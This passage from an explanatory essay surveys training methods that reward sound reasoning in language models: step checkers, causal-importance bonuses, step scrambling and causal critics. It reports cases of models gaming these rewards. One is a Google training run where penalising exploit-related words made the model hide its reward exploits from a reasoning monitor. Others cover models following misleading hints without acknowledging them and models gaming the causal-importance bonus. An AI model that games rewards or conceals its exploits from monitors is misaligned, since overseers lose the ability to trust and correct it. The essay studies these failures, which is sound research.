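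Even in this case, the process reward taught the model to multiply, because it had to multiply to write those products. The model has also already written the correct number when it chooses, which may make using the calculation easier than ignoring it. That is a plausible guess about how models learn, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues recognise that a checker may rely on shortcuts too. They argue that their theorem still holds as long as the model's shortcut and the checker's are "not perfectly aligned", by which they mean that the two sets of failures are disjoint or orthogonal. These conditions are very different, since two sets of failures that share a tenth of their cases are not perfectly aligned but are not disjoint either.

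A small overlap can be enough to defeat the checker. Suppose a model has ten ways of writing an unsound step and uses them equally often. The checker always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth, so at the start of training it catches 90% of unsound steps. Training then makes the nine rarer but not the tenth, so the checker catches a shrinking share of unsound steps even though the checker itself has not changed. Measuring the overlap before training would not have predicted this. Gupta and Joshi's survey found the same weakness in checks on final answers.

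Chen and colleagues suggest using several dissimilar checkers. If three checkers each miss 10% of unsound steps independently, only 0.1% of those steps get past all three. But checkers trained on similar text may well miss the same steps, and if all three miss the same 10%, they offer no more protection than one. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that good step labels are expensive, and hard to define when it is unclear which steps are correct.

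### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

No step check, however accurate, detects a valid derivation that the model ignored. Yu and colleagues tried to reward the missing property directly by adding one of their two measures to the outcome reward. Causal importance (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the text before it, and sufficiency measures whether another model can recover the answer from that text alone. The reward for a response became

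outcome reward + β × CIR,

or the same with sufficiency in place of CIR. A weight of 1 worked best for both. To save computation, they cut the reasoning at ten points instead of after every token.

Training on either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary outcome training. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency after deleting any restatement of the question, and still found gains. The bonus did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, because it provides no information about how to solve them.

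The causal measure has a loophole, however, because it gives a larger bonus for holding back useful information until the end than for spreading it through the reasoning. In the earlier three-step example, the probability of answering 408 rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1, which gave a CIR of 0.36. If the model instead writes two empty remarks and does all the work in the last step, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and CIR rises to 0.51.

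*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group despite the shared surnames, reports signs of this problem. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle with various bonuses for correct answers. The CIR bonus shortened the reasoning to 316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 under outcome reward alone. A similar bonus, which checks whether the answer changes when the reasoning is cut short, shortened it to 350. After training with either bonus, the reasoning explicitly derived the answer in no more than 30% of responses.

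The two groups disagree less than these figures suggest. On new puzzles of the kinds used in training, the CIR bonus lowered the Gemma model's accuracy by only 2 points, close to what Yu and colleagues had found. The larger drop, from 41.8% to 34.2%, was on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, and it depended on the training set. When the researchers trained on just one of the two kinds of puzzle, accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds was higher with the CIR bonus (43.4%) than with outcome reward alone (39.2%).

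### Scrambling the steps

The CRoS team propose changing the order of the steps instead of removing any. If an argument builds towards its answer, shuffling its lines should make that answer harder to predict, even though every line is still there. The method works as follows:

1. It splits the reasoning at line breaks and produces two random reorderings, which must differ substantially from the original. It skips reasoning with fewer than four lines.
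2. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the answer, given the question and the reasoning.
3. The score is F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(scrambled orders).
4. Among the correct responses to each question, the method ranks the scores and adds a bonus between −0.3 and +0.3. Wrong answers get no bonus.

For a one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 in the original order and 0.6 after scrambling, F is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The ranking also provides a training signal when every sampled answer is correct and the outcome reward alone can't distinguish between responses.

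The table compares models trained with different bonuses. The "planted errors" bonus rewards a model for changing its answer when someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning. In the hint tests, the model received a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as one attributed to a professor. The fourth column shows how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning, counting only cases where the hint had changed a correct answer.

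| Added to the outcome reward | Average tokens | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Hint acknowledged | Followed the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| CIR | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Planted errors | 754 | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Scrambling | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

Scrambling kept the reasoning long and gave the highest accuracy, but its lead over outcome reward shrank from 5 points to 1.3 on a test set five times as large. A larger, 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 2 points.

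The evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. With one attempt per problem, the scrambling model answered correctly 45.8% of the time, and both the answer and the reasoning were right, according to another model, in 19.4% of attempts. After outcome training, the figures were 44.2% and 18.8%. About 42% of correct answers came with sound reasoning in each case, so the bonus slightly increased the number of correct answers but did not make them a better sign of correct reasoning.

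The results with hints are mixed too. The model acknowledged a hint's influence more often, but it also followed wrong hints more often and refused fewer unanswerable questions. If the last two columns describe comparable cases, it followed a wrong hint without acknowledging it about 14% of the time, compared with 11% after outcome training.

The score has these limits because it measures whether the text, in order, would lead the frozen copy of the old model to the answer. It doesn't measure whether the model in training relied on that text. A model that chooses 408 by length and then writes a well-ordered derivation can earn the full bonus. A derivation that the model did rely on can also score badly if the order of its steps doesn't matter, since 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 can be computed in either order.

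### Criticising the causal argument

An argument can also rest on a wrong assumption about cause and effect, even when each step follows from the one before. For example, a model might conclude that a drug works because most patients who took it recovered. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* proposes a critic that checks the reasoning for causal mistakes, such as overlooking a common cause or treating a correlation as the effect of an intervention. The critic does not need the correct answer, and the model tries again after the critique.

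The proposed training objective adds a penalty for epistemic regret, which is the divergence between the model's predictions of what interventions will do and their actual results. Suppose a model trained on the earlier hospital records incorrectly predicts that a useless drug works. Its predicted recovery rate is 90% if doctors give everyone the drug, but in a trial 60% of patients recover. The penalty is 0.33 bits, even if the model's predictions for the patients in the records were as accurate as possible.

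The researchers did not train a language model on this objective. They tested whether criticism led models to correct their mistakes on 1,360 written scenarios designed so that reasoning from correlation gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its initial mistakes when asked whether it was sure and 90.5% after a causal critique. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 24.5% and 77.6%. Four other models corrected about 90% or more of their mistakes after the simple question, so they had little room to improve.

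Those critiques had considerable help. They drew on explanations supplied with the test and told the model that its answer was wrong. A separate comparison used critiques of the same length and style without any causal terms:

| Model | Causal critique | Critique without causal terms | Simple question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.7% | 52.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 52.6% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from getting a detailed critique of any kind. For GPT-5.2, the causal content added no detectable benefit. In a further test, the critic had no access to the answer and did not tell the model it was wrong. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its mistakes in this test, compared with 34.5% without the causal terms. In about 300 tests on the two models, no correct answer changed to a wrong one.

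The paper's simulation trained two learners, neither of them a language model. A hidden factor influenced both X and Y, and X had no effect on Y. After 500 rounds, the learner with only outcome rewards was 99% confident that X caused Y. The other learner recorded the results of its own interventions, and its confidence fell to 1% within about 50 rounds. The second learner had better evidence as well as a different reward, so the comparison does not show how much the reward contributed.

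The researchers acknowledge that their critic examines the written reasoning, which may not match the computation behind the answer. A model rewarded for satisfying the critic might learn better causal reasoning, or it might learn to mention common causes in the right places.

### Penalising the words

Google has reported a case in which training changed a model's written reasoning more than its behaviour. Its researchers analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of letting the reasoning affect the reward. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to exploiting the reward became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest such exploits became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

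Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. If exploits rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. This was a small run, separate from any released model, and most exploits were still visible in the reasoning at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

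A calculation shows why a penalty on the text can have this effect. Suppose an honest method earns a reward of 1 on 60% of tasks, a shortcut does so on 90%, and mentioning the shortcut lowers a task's reward by 0.5. The honest method then earns 0.6 on average, the shortcut with a mention earns 0.4, and the shortcut without one earns 0.9. The penalty makes using the shortcut openly the worst of the three options, but it doesn't reduce the reward for using the shortcut without mentioning it.

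If the penalty applied to the shortcut itself, using it would earn 0.4 whether or not the model mentioned it, and the honest method would earn the most. Yang and colleagues penalised needless searches in this way, regardless of what the model wrote about them. But a program can check the record that a search leaves, whereas choosing an answer by its length leaves no such record, and a counterfactual test may be the only reliable way to detect it.

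The same reasoning applies to rewards for good steps. They reinforce text that the checker approves of, along with whatever computation produced it. Sometimes the easiest way to produce that text is to reason correctly, and then the model improves. If the model can produce the text just as easily with a shortcut, the reward does not discourage the shortcut.

### Valid steps towards the wrong goal

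Even a perfect step checker, applied to a model that really uses its reasoning, would not show what the model is trying to achieve. The medical system that aims for a normal blood test instead of recovery might reason that one drug corrects the test in 95% of patients and another in 80%, and prescribe the first. The figures are accurate, the conclusion follows, and the choice depends on the argument, as scrambling the steps or cutting them short would show. The same reasoning always led to the right prescription in training, because the patients who recovered were exactly those whose tests returned to normal.

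A checker could examine the model's aim as well as its steps, but the model doesn't have to state its aim. Its argument could naturally end with "The first drug gives better results", which is true of the test results but not necessarily of the disease. To catch the problem, the checker would have to suspect that the two might differ.

Step rewards can also create proxy goals. In the game with keys and chests, the agent needed keys to open chests, so a designer might have added a small reward for each key. Even when only chests earned reward, the agent collected more keys than it could use. Rewarding keys would have given it a reason to collect the extras even in training.
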